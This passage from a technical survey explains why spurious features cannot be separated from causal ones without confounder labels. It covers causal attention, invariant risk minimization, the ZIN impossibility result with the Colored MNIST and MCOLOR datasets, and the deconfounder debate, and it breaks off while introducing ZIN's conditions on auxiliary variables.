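# Removing Spurious Correlations Without Confounder Labels: Causal Attention, Its Alternatives and Its Limits

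## Spurious features, confounders and attention

A spurious correlation is a statistical link between an input feature and the label that holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. Models trained to predict labels learn these links along with the genuine ones because both lower the training error. If a set of animal photographs shows birds mostly on the ground, a classifier trained on it can do well by recognising soil and grass, but it may then label a bear on the ground as a bird. *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows this mistake in a network trained on NICO, a set of photographs of objects in varied contexts.

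The bird's shape is a *causal feature*, meaning that its relation to the label stays the same when the context changes. The ground is a *spurious feature*, which predicts "bird" only because of where photographers happened to find birds. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, use a similar example, cows in green pastures and camels in deserts, and call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task as well as the image. If the task were to classify habitats, the ground would be the causal feature and the bird could be spurious.

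### The causal graph and the back-door adjustment

A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. Wang and colleagues draw one for image recognition with four nodes: the image X, the label Y, the context S and a mediator M. An arrow runs from X to Y because annotators label an image for its content. Arrows also run from S to X, because the context determines what ends up in the picture, and from S to Y. S is a *confounder*, a common cause that makes the input and the label correlate without one causing the other. A *mediator* lies on the causal route from the input to the label, X → M → Y; a bird's wing is the standard example.

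Wang and colleagues justify the arrow from S to Y by noting that trained models use context as a cue. This is a loose use of the notation, because arrows normally represent the process that produced the data. The safer reading is that habitat determines which animals are photographed, and therefore which labels annotators assign.

From X one can now reach Y by going backwards along the arrow from S and then forwards to the label: X ← S → Y. This is a back-door path. As Pearl, in *Causal inference in statistics*, explains, back-door paths carry the spurious association between two variables, while paths that follow the arrows from X to Y carry the causal one. A set of variables is enough to remove the spurious part if it blocks every back-door path and contains no descendant of X (nothing that X itself causes, directly or through other variables). With such a set in hand, the *back-door adjustment*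 gives the causal effect:

$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_s P(Y \mid X, s)\,P(s)$$

The symbol do(X) means that we set X by intervention instead of observing it. The ordinary conditional probability is the same sum with P(s | X) in place of P(s). Observing X changes the probability of each context s, so the adjustment weights each context by how common it is overall.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are 1,000 photographs, half on the ground and half on water, and the cue is dry leaves somewhere in the frame. Leaves appear in 90% of the ground images and 10% of the water images. Whether or not leaves are present, 80% of the ground images and 20% of the water images are of birds.

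| Context | Images | Images with leaves | Birds among images with leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | 500 | 450 | 360 |
| Water | 500 | 50 | 10 |

Of the 500 images with leaves, 370 show a bird, so P(bird | leaves) = 0.74, compared with 0.26 for images without leaves. The adjustment instead weights the two contexts equally, which gives P(bird | do(leaves)) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. P(bird | do(no leaves)) is also 0.5, as is the share of birds in the whole collection, so leaves are correlated with birds but have no effect on whether an image shows one.

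The figure of 0.74 is still the right forecast for a new photograph from the same source, and a classifier that uses it will score better on such photographs than one that does not. The forecast fails only when the association between leaves and ground weakens, as it would if someone scattered leaves on a jetty.

Applying the formula requires knowing the context of every image, and each context must occur with each value of the cue. One also must not adjust for the mediator. If the contexts separate birds with spread wings from birds with folded ones, adjusting for them removes part of what makes the image a picture of a bird. When the confounder is unobserved but a suitable mediator is recorded, *front-door adjustment* estimates the effect through the mediator instead.

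### Environments, groups and worst-group accuracy

An *environment*, or domain, is a part of the data within which the spurious correlation has one fixed strength. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, 80% of the cows in one country stand in green pastures, and 90% in another. A model trained on the pooled pictures would use the pasture because both figures are high, but the difference between them shows that the correlation is unstable. Shuffling all the data together, as is usual, destroys this evidence. Arjovsky and colleagues point to MNIST, whose handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions but reached most users as one carefully mixed set.

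A *partition* divides the training examples into splits that stand in for environments. Splitting a dataset randomly in half doesn't help, because both halves follow the same distribution and so don't show what varies. Splitting it along an arbitrary variable can introduce new spurious correlations and break the invariance one was looking for.

*Groups* are a finer unit. A group holds the examples that share both a class and a value of the spurious attribute; *Let Samples Speak* (2025) writes it as a pair g = (a, y) of attribute and label. Birds on the ground form one group, bears on the ground another. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy of a classifier h on the group where it does worst:

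$$\mathrm{WGA}(h) = \min_{g}\ \frac{1}{|D_g|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D_g} \mathbb{1}[h(x) = y]$$

where D_g is the set of examples in group g. Average accuracy can hide a total failure here. In the toy data of *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), the label depends on two coordinates of the input through an exclusive-or, and a third coordinate merely agrees with the label on a fraction 1 − λ of the examples. A rule that outputs the third coordinate has average accuracy 1 − λ and worst-group accuracy zero. With λ at 0.05, that is 95% on average and nothing right in the minority groups.

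The best-known benchmark for this is Waterbirds. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the dataset, made by placing bird photographs on new backgrounds. The classes are waterbird and landbird, and the backgrounds are water and land. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. A model trained with *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), the ordinary method of minimizing average loss on the training data, could get all 56 wrong and lose only 1.2 points of training accuracy.

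Their ResNet-50, a standard image network, reached 97.3% average test accuracy under ERM but 60.0% on the worst group, not far above the 50% expected by chance with two classes. The network had fitted every group in the training set perfectly, including the 56, so it had memorised the exceptions without learning to generalize from them. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ERM training early, the average was still 93.8%, but the worst group fell to 6.7%, so far below chance that the network must have been systematically predicting the label from the background. More recent ERM results vary too; *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports 64.9% on the worst group and 90.7% on average. A claimed improvement over ERM therefore depends on which result is used as the baseline.

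### Invariant risk minimization

If the spurious correlation varies between environments, one can search for features whose relation to the label does not. *Invariant risk minimization* (IRM), the proposal of Arjovsky and colleagues, splits the model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w on top of it. The goal is a representation on which one classifier is optimal in every environment at once:

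$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for all } e$$

Here R^e is the average loss in environment e. Minimizing the sum favors features that predict well. The constraint excludes features such as the pasture, because the best classifier using them differs between the two countries.

Each constraint contains an optimization problem of its own, which makes the whole, in the words of *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), "highly non-convex and difficult to solve". Arjovsky and colleagues therefore train with a simpler version, IRMv1:

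$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2$$

Now Φ is the entire predictor and w is a dummy scalar fixed at 1. The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second, the *gradient penalty*, is positive when scaling the predictor's output slightly up or down would lower the loss in environment e, which means the predictor is not optimal there. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

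A small regression problem from the same paper makes the penalty concrete. Y equals X₁ plus noise, and X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1, so that X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ an effect. X₁ and the noise in Y both have variance σ², which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Least-squares regression on X₁ alone yields the coefficient 1 in both. On X₂ alone the coefficient is σ²/(σ² + ½), or 0.952 in one environment and 0.976 in the other. Suppose we compromise and predict 0.96·X₂. Under squared loss the gradient with respect to w is then about +0.3 in the first environment and −1.2 in the second: one calls for shrinking the output and the other for stretching it, and no coefficient except zero satisfies both. Predicting X₁ makes both gradients vanish. So does predicting zero everywhere, and it takes the ordinary loss term to rule that out. ERM on the pooled data, meanwhile, puts most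 of the weight on X₂, which is nearly a copy of the answer. (No confounder is involved here. An effect of the label can be a spurious feature as well.)

*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) lists several later methods built on the IRMv1 penalty. However, IRMv1 only approximates IRM. According to *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), experiments have shown that it behaves quite differently from the full IRM objective and fails even in simple problems. Guarantees proved for IRM therefore do not automatically apply to methods that use IRMv1's gradient penalty.

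### Attention

Attention in a neural network is a learned weighting of features. The network uses the input to compute a weight for each part of its internal representation, then multiplies each part by its weight so that some parts affect later computation more than others.

In convolutional networks the representation is a stack of feature maps, called channels, each of which responds to some pattern at each position in the image. Woo, Park and colleagues (2018), in *CBAM*, weight it in two steps. Channel attention comes first and concerns *what* is in the image. The module takes the average and the maximum of each channel over all positions, passes both through a small shared network, adds the results and squashes them to between 0 and 1, which leaves one weight per channel. Spatial attention then concerns *where*. The module takes the average and the maximum over channels at each position,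 and a 7 × 7 convolution turns these two maps into one weight per position. In symbols, with ⊗ for element-wise multiplication and F for the feature maps,

$$F' = M_c(F) \otimes F, \qquad F'' = M_s(F') \otimes F'$$

The module trains end to end with the rest of the network. Adding it to a ResNet-50 cut the error on ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, from 24.56% to 22.66%.

Self-attention, the form used in transformers, compares parts of the input with one another. An image transformer cuts the picture into patches and computes three vectors for each patch by learned linear maps: a query q, a key k and a value v. The match between one patch's query and another's key sets how much of the second patch's value flows into the first:

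$$\mathrm{Attention}(q,k,v) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q k^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) v$$

The softmax makes the weights for each patch positive and lets them sum to 1, and d is the length of the key vectors.

In both forms, the weights are trained only by the classification loss, with no labels marking where the bird is. If weight on the ground lowers the loss, training puts weight there, and nothing in the objective distinguishes this from weight on the wing. Sometimes the spurious feature predicts the training labels better than the real one does. Arjovsky and colleagues coloured the MNIST digits so that digit shape agrees with the label 75% of the time, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. In their test environment colour agrees only 10% of the time, so a classifier that relied on colour alone would be wrong on 90% of the images. The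 simplicity of the spurious feature also matters. In the experiments of *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), networks relied almost exclusively on the confounding feature when it was as simple as background brightness or the opacity of a watermark.

Wang and colleagues found that adding the attention module of Woo and colleagues to a ResNet-18 raised accuracy when test images came from the same distribution as the training images, but lowered it when they did not. This is compatible with the heatmaps Woo and colleagues had reported, in which attention sharpened the focus on the target object. When the test images share the training set's backgrounds, a gain in accuracy could come from either the object or its usual surroundings.

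*Causal attention* is attention trained to select causal features. Wang and colleagues' module, CaaM, infers its own partition of the training data for this purpose. Causal attention is different from the *causal mask* of language models, which sets the attention weights on later words to zero so that a model writing text from left to right cannot use the word it has to predict. "Causal" there refers to the order of the words, and a model with a causal mask can depend on spurious features as heavily as any other.

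### What "unsupervised" means here

Wang and colleagues describe CaaM as labelling the confounders "in unsupervised fashion". The training data have no context labels, such as which birds stood on the ground, but they do have class labels, and every loss in the training procedure uses them. "Unsupervised" is therefore weaker here than in its usual machine learning sense, which means using no labels at all. The description also does not establish whether the data and class labels determine the confounder. This is a question of *identifiability*, which means that the distribution of the observed data and the stated assumptions allow only one answer.

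Confounder labels can also enter a method through its validation data. Many methods infer which examples are in the minority from the course of training, so they require choosing an epoch at which to intervene. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) points out that researchers in practice choose this epoch using group-labelled validation data, which reintroduces the supervision the methods were supposed to avoid. Someone with no group labels cannot repeat that step and should not expect to match the published score.

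### Features that matter only in context

A model can safely ignore the background in Waterbirds, where by construction a new background never changes the species, but it can't ignore every spurious feature in text. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) separates features that are irrelevant to the label from features whose effect depends on the rest of the text. The name of a director in a film review is irrelevant, because replacing "Spielberg" with another name doesn't change the sentiment. Negation words are of the second kind. In natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, "not" appears with contradiction far too often in the training data, because the crowdworkers who wrote the examples often negated the given sentence to contradict it. Yet without the "not" in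 "the differential will not grow", nobody can work out the label.

Joshi and colleagues define the distinction with two counterfactual probabilities. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that replacing the feature in an example would change the example's label. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature to an example that lacks it and has a different label would produce the label in question. Irrelevant features score low on both. Negation words are high in necessity and low in sufficiency, so a good model has to use them in combination with other features.

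Methods that erase a feature do badly when the feature is necessary but not sufficient for the label. Joshi and colleagues tested this with one such feature for entailment, lexical overlap, which is the share of words in the second sentence that also occur in the first. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model, on data in which the overlap no longer correlated with the label, and then projected the overlap out of its representations step by step. After about 300 steps, the feature was largely gone and accuracy on the minority group had dropped sharply. Projecting out an irrelevant feature, a "!!" they had added to the end of some sentences, did little damage. They argue that a necessary feature works in combination with others, as in a double negation, so removing it also removes the combinations.

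Balancing the data so that the feature no longer predicts the label is less drastic and often helps, but it does not stop the feature from affecting the model's performance. Models trained only on high-overlap pairs with balanced labels still did poorly on low-overlap pairs, even though overlap did not predict the label in their training data. Low-overlap pairs often require knowledge of the world, such as the fact that northern Canada is cold, while high-overlap pairs may need only a synonym.

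Both probabilities depend on what the label would have been if the feature had been different, which no dataset records. Joshi and colleagues concede that computing them takes a lot of resources and that a person has to review the altered examples, though they think domain knowledge is often enough to judge whether a feature is high or low in necessity. That judgement has to come before choosing a method, because a method that removes every feature that correlates too strongly with the label would remove "not" along with "Spielberg".

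## Whether the training data alone can tell causal from spurious features

Without confounder labels, a training set contains only inputs and class labels, usually pooled from unrecorded sources. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that such data does not determine which features are causal, however many examples there are. Their argument starts from a dataset small enough to check by hand.

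### One dataset, two explanations

The label Y and two features, X₁ and X₂, each take the value 0 or 1. Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the features match it as follows:

| Features that match the label | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.6375 |
| Only X₁ | 0.1125 |
| Only X₂ | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.0375 |

Suppose that X₁ is the causal feature. A fair coin sets X₁, and the label copies it with probability 0.75 and takes the opposite value otherwise. X₂ then copies the label, with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other. Each environment supplies half of the data, so in the pooled data X₂ matches the label with probability 0.85. Since X₂ depends only on the label and its own noise, whether it matches is independent of whether X₁ does, and the four probabilities are simple products:

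$$\begin{aligned}
\text{both:} &\quad 0.75 \times 0.85 = 0.6375 \\
\text{only } X_1\text{:} &\quad 0.75 \times 0.15 = 0.1125 \\
\text{only } X_2\text{:} &\quad 0.25 \times 0.85 = 0.2125 \\
\text{neither:} &\quad 0.25 \times 0.15 = 0.0375
\end{aligned}$$

Now suppose X₂ is causal instead. The coin sets X₂, the label copies it with probability 0.85, and X₁ copies the label with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.7 in the other, which averages to 0.75. The products are the same as before, so the two processes give the same pooled distribution, and no algorithm can tell from the pooled data which process generated them.

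The difference matters when the model is used in a new environment. The most accurate rule on the pooled data is to predict the value of X₂, which is right 85% of the time. If X₂ is causal, the rule stays 85% accurate in every environment. Suppose, however, that the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time in the new environment. If X₁ is causal, predicting X₂ is then right 10% of the time. Predicting X₁ is right 75% of the time if X₁ is causal and 10% if X₂ is. No rule based on these two features can score above about 55% in both cases.

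Environment labels would settle the matter. These are the same probabilities before pooling:

| Features that match | X₁ causal, env. 1 | X₁ causal, env. 2 | X₂ causal, env. 1 | X₂ causal, env. 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.680 | 0.595 |
| Only X₁ | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.120 | 0.105 |
| Only X₂ | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.170 | 0.255 |
| Neither | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.045 |
| **X₁ in total** | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
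| **X₂ in total** | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The causal feature, whether X₁ or X₂, matches the label at the same rate in both environments, and the other feature does not. IRM selects features by this constancy, so it would choose correctly in either case.

Environment labels only help if the environments differ in the right way. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure this difference with a separation parameter γ, which reflects how far the average values of the spurious features move between environments when the causal features are held fixed. When γ is zero, the causal features can be unidentifiable even with these labels and unlimited data. Zhou and colleagues also construct cases where an exhaustive search would find the causal direction from a reasonable number of samples but no fast algorithm would, provided that a sparse-recovery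 problem is as hard as they assume. These worst cases don't show that ordinary image datasets are as difficult.

### Why splitting the data oneself does not help

Reconstructing missing environments by partitioning the pooled data is difficult because the data can be split to make either X₁ or X₂ look causal. Suppose one group contains the examples where X₁ matches the label and the other contains the rest. X₁ then matches 100% of the time in the first group and never in the second, while X₂ matches 85% of the time in both (0.6375/0.75 and 0.2125/0.25), so X₂ looks causal. If the examples are instead grouped by whether X₂ matches, X₁ looks causal because it matches 75% of the time in both groups.

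Lin and colleagues prove a more general version of this for methods that search for the partition in which features vary the most. If such a method can split examples using any function of the input and label, or can weight each example separately, some partitions make a causal feature look unstable, and the method may discard it. CaaM also infers its partition from images and class labels, so it needs some further reason for that partition to separate contexts rather than, say, easy birds from difficult ones.

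### The general theorem

The numbers in the example are not special. Lin and colleagues assume that the data come from a structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and an independent noise term. The invariant features X_v are the direct causes of the label, the remaining features X_s are spurious, and the input X is a scrambled version of both from which one could in principle recover them. Their Theorem 1 takes any joint distribution P(X, Y) pooled from several environments, with the mild condition that P(X_s, Y) ≠ 0. It states that there are other features X′_v and X′_s such that

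- X′_v differs from X_v and contains at least part of X_s;
- X′_v as the invariant features and X′_s as the spurious ones, together with some noise variables, generate the same P(X, Y).

The proof rests on the chain rule of probability:

$$P(X_v, X_s, Y) = P(X_s)\,P(Y \mid X_s)\,P(X_v \mid Y, X_s)$$

This equation holds whatever the causal arrows are. Read from left to right, it is also a recipe for generating the data: draw the spurious features, then draw a label that depends on them, then draw the features that used to be causal. To turn the second step into a structural equation, one draws a number η uniformly between 0 and 1 and passes it through the inverse of the conditional cumulative distribution function:

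$$Y' = F^{-1}_{Y \mid X_s}(\eta)$$

The result has the same distribution given X_s as the original label. The same method works for the third step. In this rewritten process, the spurious features are the direct causes of the label. If there are several causal features, replacing just one of them with X_s is enough.

The theorem holds even if the whole distribution is known, as it would be with infinite data, so collecting more images from the same sources does not solve the problem. It does assume that the structural equations can take any form, and someone who knew that certain mechanisms were impossible might be able to rule out the rewritten process. The proof also uses only the pooled distribution and does not construct environments in which the formerly causal features become unstable. Lin and colleagues supply those separately in the two-feature example, with the rates of 0.8 and 0.7.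 Finally, the proof shows only that a rival explanation exists, and that explanation may seem absurd to anyone who knows what the features are.

### Colored MNIST and MCOLOR

Lin and colleagues turned the example into a pair of image datasets to find out what existing methods do when the data fit two explanations. One is Arjovsky and colleagues' Colored MNIST, which follows the process in which X₁ is causal. X₁ is the shape of the digit and X₂ is its colour, and the rates of agreement are the same as in the example.

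The other dataset, MCOLOR, reverses the roles of shape and colour. The label agrees with the colour 85% of the time, and the shape agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. When each dataset's training environments are pooled, the two datasets have the same joint distribution of shape, colour and label. In both test sets, the spurious feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

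Two of the methods in the comparison had no environment labels. EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) forms its own environments using an ordinarily trained model, and LfF (learning from failures) gives extra weight to examples that a deliberately biased network gets wrong. IRM was given the true environments. The "oracle" is ERM trained on the causal feature alone.

| Method | Environments given | Colored MNIST, train | Colored MNIST, test | MCOLOR, train | MCOLOR, test |
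|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (oracle) | No | 75.2% | 72.1% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| ERM | No | 86.4% | 14.5% | 86.3% | 80.1% |
| IRM | Yes | 71.4% | 66.4% | 84.9% | 84.7% |
| EIIL | No | 72.5% | 67.2% | 74.0% | 17.8% |
| LfF | No | 76.7% | 21.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |

EIIL slightly outperforms IRM on Colored MNIST without needing environment labels, by relying on shape, which is the causal feature there. It also relies on shape on MCOLOR, where shape is spurious, and scores 17.8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Its success on Colored MNIST therefore doesn't show that environment labels are unnecessary. The two-feature example suggests why EIIL relies on shape in both cases. Colour is the better predictor in both training sets, so an ordinarily trained model relies mostly on colour. Splitting the data by that model's errors roughly separates the images whose colour matches the label from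 those whose colour doesn't, and shape then looks stable across the two groups. EIIL thus favours the feature that ordinary training relies on less, whether that feature is causal or spurious.

LfF and ERM tend to rely on colour in both datasets. Their good scores on MCOLOR are no more evidence of causal learning than EIIL's good score on Colored MNIST. ERM, which doesn't try to remove spurious correlations, scores about six points higher than LfF on MCOLOR.

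The training accuracies would not have revealed the problem. ERM and LfF have almost the same training accuracy on the two datasets, and EIIL's differs by only 1.5 points, as expected for two samples from one distribution. The only exception is IRM, which has extra information. Its training accuracy rises from 71.4% to 84.9% as it switches from shape to colour.

MCOLOR may seem perverse because we know that nobody labels handwritten digits by their colour, but that is knowledge about the task and isn't in the pixels. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, point out that relying on shape and ignoring background texture is right for recognising birds in unusual places, whereas prioritising colour or texture would be sensible for traffic signs or for segmenting medical images.

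### Similar results for hidden factors

Lin and colleagues compare their theorem to older results about recovering hidden variables. One of these concerns independent component analysis, which tries to recover independent signals from mixtures of them, such as individual voices from recordings of a crowded room. If the mixing may be nonlinear, independence is not enough to determine the signals, because many different sets of independent signals, each with its own mixing function, would produce the same recordings.

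*Disentanglement* has the same problem. It aims for a representation in which each coordinate follows one factor of variation, such as an object's size or position. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that learning such a representation without labels is impossible unless one makes assumptions about both the models and the data.

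For example, if two independent factors have standard normal distributions, rotating the plane they span by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates that are also independent and standard normal. The same observations could have come from either pair. But each new coordinate depends on both original factors, so a representation that separates the original factors mixes the new ones. The theorem extends this to any two or more independent factors with a density. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), Locatello's thesis, explains that the alternative factors are constructed so that a change in any one original factor changes all of them.

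Locatello and colleagues also trained many models and found that the training losses enforced the properties they were designed to encourage, but they could not identify the well-disentangled models without some supervision. A user of EIIL or LfF would face the same difficulty with the training accuracies above.

### The dispute over the deconfounder

Statisticians had the most heated version of this argument, over whether one can infer an unobserved confounder from the data and then adjust for it. *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (Wang and Blei, 2018) proposed doing so when many causes affect one outcome. In an example from *Multiple Causes* (2019), the causes are the foods people eat, the outcome is body fat, and the unobserved confounder is lifestyle. Lifestyle affects many food choices, so the correlations among the foods contain information about it. The method, called the *deconfounder*,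 fits a factor model, in which a few hidden variables account for the correlations among the causes. It then infers the values of those variables for each person and adjusts for them as though they had been measured. Wang and Blei claimed that this required weaker assumptions than classical causal inference.

D'Amour (2019) answered with two counterexamples in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*. In one, all relationships are linear and the noise is Gaussian. We can infer from the causes that they share a hidden variable, but we can't determine its scale, and different scales imply different causal effects for the same observed data. In his numerical example, the data are compatible with effects of the opposite sign and with effects nearly twice as large as the true ones. Adding more causes doesn't necessarily narrow the range of compatible effects.

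In the other counterexample, all variables are binary and the factor model is unique. For any given combination of causes, the data then determine how often the outcome occurs and how often the hidden variable is present, but not how often the two occur together. The causal effect generally depends on this undetermined number. D'Amour simulated 15,000 data points and estimated the effect with a weak regularization penalty that would normally be harmless. Here, the penalty moved the estimate to arbitrary values within the range the data allowed. In a neural network, the architecture and training schedule could similarly influence which value within that range is estimated, without the user noticing.

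If the causes instead reveal the hidden confounder exactly, each combination of causes occurs with only one value of the confounder, so the back-door adjustment lacks the comparisons it needs. D'Amour combines the two cases in a theorem showing that the effect is identified only if there is no confounding or one restricts the form of the relation between the outcome, the causes and the confounder.

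Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2019), in *Comment on "Blessings of Multiple Causes"*, called the deconfounder's premise incorrect. They denied that a variable controls for the confounding just because it makes the causes conditionally independent. Wang and Blei (2019) disagreed in a reply that reuses the title of their original paper. They consider the theory sound when no unobserved confounder affects only a single cause, the causes determine the substitute confounder, and the causes do not depend on one another. They wrote that the deconfounder is "not a black-box solution to causal inference". Wang and Blei (2020), in *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder*, added that the counterexamples of Ogburn and colleagues violate the required assumptions.

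Even on this defence, the correlations among the causes are informative only when combined with assumptions that the data do not establish, which is the point that matters for spurious features. Imai and Jiang, who praised the method in their *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2019), likewise concluded that it cannot identify the effects without further restrictions, and warned that these might severely limit its use. D'Amour remained sceptical of using it to estimate a single number, though in his *Comment* (2019) he thought the work could be useful for sensitivity analysis, which maps the range of effects that the data allow.

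### What an appeal to built-in preferences has to show

The best reply to these results is that they cover every conceivable process and learner, whereas real data have structure and real networks have inductive biases. For instance, a network's tendency to learn simple features early may help identify which features are spurious. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a later version of Locatello's work, accepts that what is impossible for arbitrary processes may be possible in practice. It adds, however, that the biases must suit the data as well as the model, since a bias that reliably picks out one solution is useful only if that solution is the true one. Lin and colleagues think that existing methods work, where they do, because of such biases.

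The reply is correct, but it has to be justified separately for each method and dataset. EIIL and LfF need a first model that relies mainly on the spurious feature. On Waterbirds, early training probably produces one, because the early-stopped ERM model of Sagawa and colleagues classified only 6.7% of the worst group correctly. However, measuring that accuracy required group labels.

Simulations by Lin and colleagues show how easily the condition can fail. They generated data in which the spurious feature matched the label 99.9% of the time in the first half of a period and 70% in the second, or about 85% overall. When the causal feature matched the label 80% of the time, making it the weaker of the two, accuracy in the worst test environment was 25.8% with ERM and 49.2% with EIIL. When they raised the causal feature's figure to 90% and changed nothing else, worst-environment accuracy was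 57.3% with ERM and 16.8% with EIIL.

Results on real data are similarly mixed. Lin and colleagues trained models to recognise smiles in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, using a training set in which most of the women smiled and most of the men did not. In the worst test case, EIIL scored 50.5% and LfF 44.4%, compared with 47.6% for ERM and 75.0% for IRM with the gender labels. Both methods helped on satellite data when models trained on land outside Africa were tested on Africa. EIIL scored 64.8% and LfF 61.7%, against 58.3% for ERM. Lin and colleagues conjecture that EIIL's first model had learned the spurious features here, as the method requires.

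Other methods require different evidence. Heterogeneous risk minimization, for example, alternates between clustering the data and learning invariant features, and it assumes that spurious features differ more between clusters than causal features do. Relying on it for bird photographs would require showing that the clusters separate land backgrounds from water backgrounds rather than, say, large birds from small ones.

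Assuming that one kind of feature is always stronger is also not enough. In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) proved an impossibility result like that of Lin and colleagues for graphs such as molecules, where one part of the graph is causal and another accompanies it. They then proposed an assumption called *variation consistency*, which requires the same part, causal or spurious, to correlate more strongly with the label in every training environment. According to Chen and colleagues, this resolves the counterexample in *ZIN*.

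The pooled data are not enough to identify the causal feature, even if we assume that the causal and spurious features keep the same order of strength in every environment. If X₁ is causal, its agreement is 0.75, below the spurious feature's 0.8 and 0.9 in the two environments. If X₂ is causal, its agreement is 0.85, above the spurious feature's 0.8 and 0.7. Both processes satisfy the assumption and produce the same pooled data. To tell them apart, one would also need to know whether the causal or the spurious feature is stronger.

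GALA, the method that Chen and colleagues built on this assumption, nevertheless did well in their experiments. With a causal strength of 0.7 and a spurious strength of 0.9, it reached 72.5%, while the next best method without privileged information reached 46.2%. It also did about as well as the best alternatives when the causal part was stronger. But none of the four synthetic datasets in that comparison mirrors another, as MCOLOR mirrors Colored MNIST. For example, one has a causal strength of 0.8 and a spurious strength of 0.9, but none has the reverse. The proof for GALA also assumes that a helper model's right and wrong predictions separate the data by their spurious correlations, which is again a claim about what that model has learned.

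A user can at least test whether the data support more than one choice of features. Teney and colleagues train several models on the same data, with one penalty that forces the models to depend on different features and another that keeps those features realistic. If several models fit the training and validation data about equally well, the task is *underspecified*: the dataset contains too little information to perform the task as intended. In one example, three models that answer questions about images agreed on most of the training and validation data but relied on different visual clues. A user cannot choose between such models by their accuracy on held-out data from the same source. Teney and colleagues leave the user to supply another way to choose, such as validation data from a different distribution or the judgement of someone who knows the field.

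## What extra information makes the separation possible

Photographs usually come with a time and often a place, satellite images have coordinates, and house sales have dates. These records don't identify the spurious feature, but they can help separate it from the causal ones if the spurious correlation changes with time or place. Lin and colleagues proved that inputs and labels alone are not enough for this, and built a method called ZIN that uses such a record as an *auxiliary variable* Z to divide the data into environments. ZIN needs Z only for training.

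### Learning the environments from time, place or metadata

ZIN has a function ρ that takes an example's Z and returns K weights between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. A photograph taken in May might belong 80% to one environment and 20% to another. The user chooses K, which had little effect in the experiments. The loss in environment k counts each example by its weight:

$$R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega,\Phi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\rho^{(k)}(z_i)\,\ell\big(f_\omega(\Phi(x_i)),y_i\big)$$

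Here Φ extracts the features and ω is a classifier that all environments share. ZIN also fits a separate classifier ω_k on the same features in each environment. If the separate classifier has a lower loss than the shared one, the features relate to the label differently in that environment. The sum of these differences is the invariance penalty:

$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\,\omega_1,\dots,\omega_K}\ R(\omega,\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega,\Phi)-R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega_k,\Phi)\big]$$

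Maximizing over ρ finds the division, among those that Z permits, in which the current features look least stable. Minimizing over Φ and ω then favors features that predict well and stay stable even under that division.

In the two-feature dataset from the previous section, suppose that X₁ is causal and that Z reveals the environment. With X₁ alone, the loss is 0.811 bits and the penalty is zero. Adding the spurious feature lowers the loss to 0.511 bits and raises the penalty to only 0.0123 bits. The loss therefore falls by 0.300 bits while the weighted penalty rises by 0.0123λ, so ZIN leaves the spurious feature out only if λ is above about 24. λ has to be larger when the environments are more alike.

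Because the full problem is hard to optimize, Lin and colleagues train a simpler version that replaces the differences in loss with gradient penalties like those of IRMv1. They first train an ordinary model while adjusting ρ to maximize that model's penalty. They then freeze ρ and train with the penalty switched on. This last stage is essentially IRMv1 with learned environments, so it has IRMv1's weaknesses.

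### Which auxiliary variables work

Write H(Y | X) for the lowest expected loss that any classifier could reach when predicting Y from X. ZIN selects exactly the causal features X_v if Z meets two conditions:

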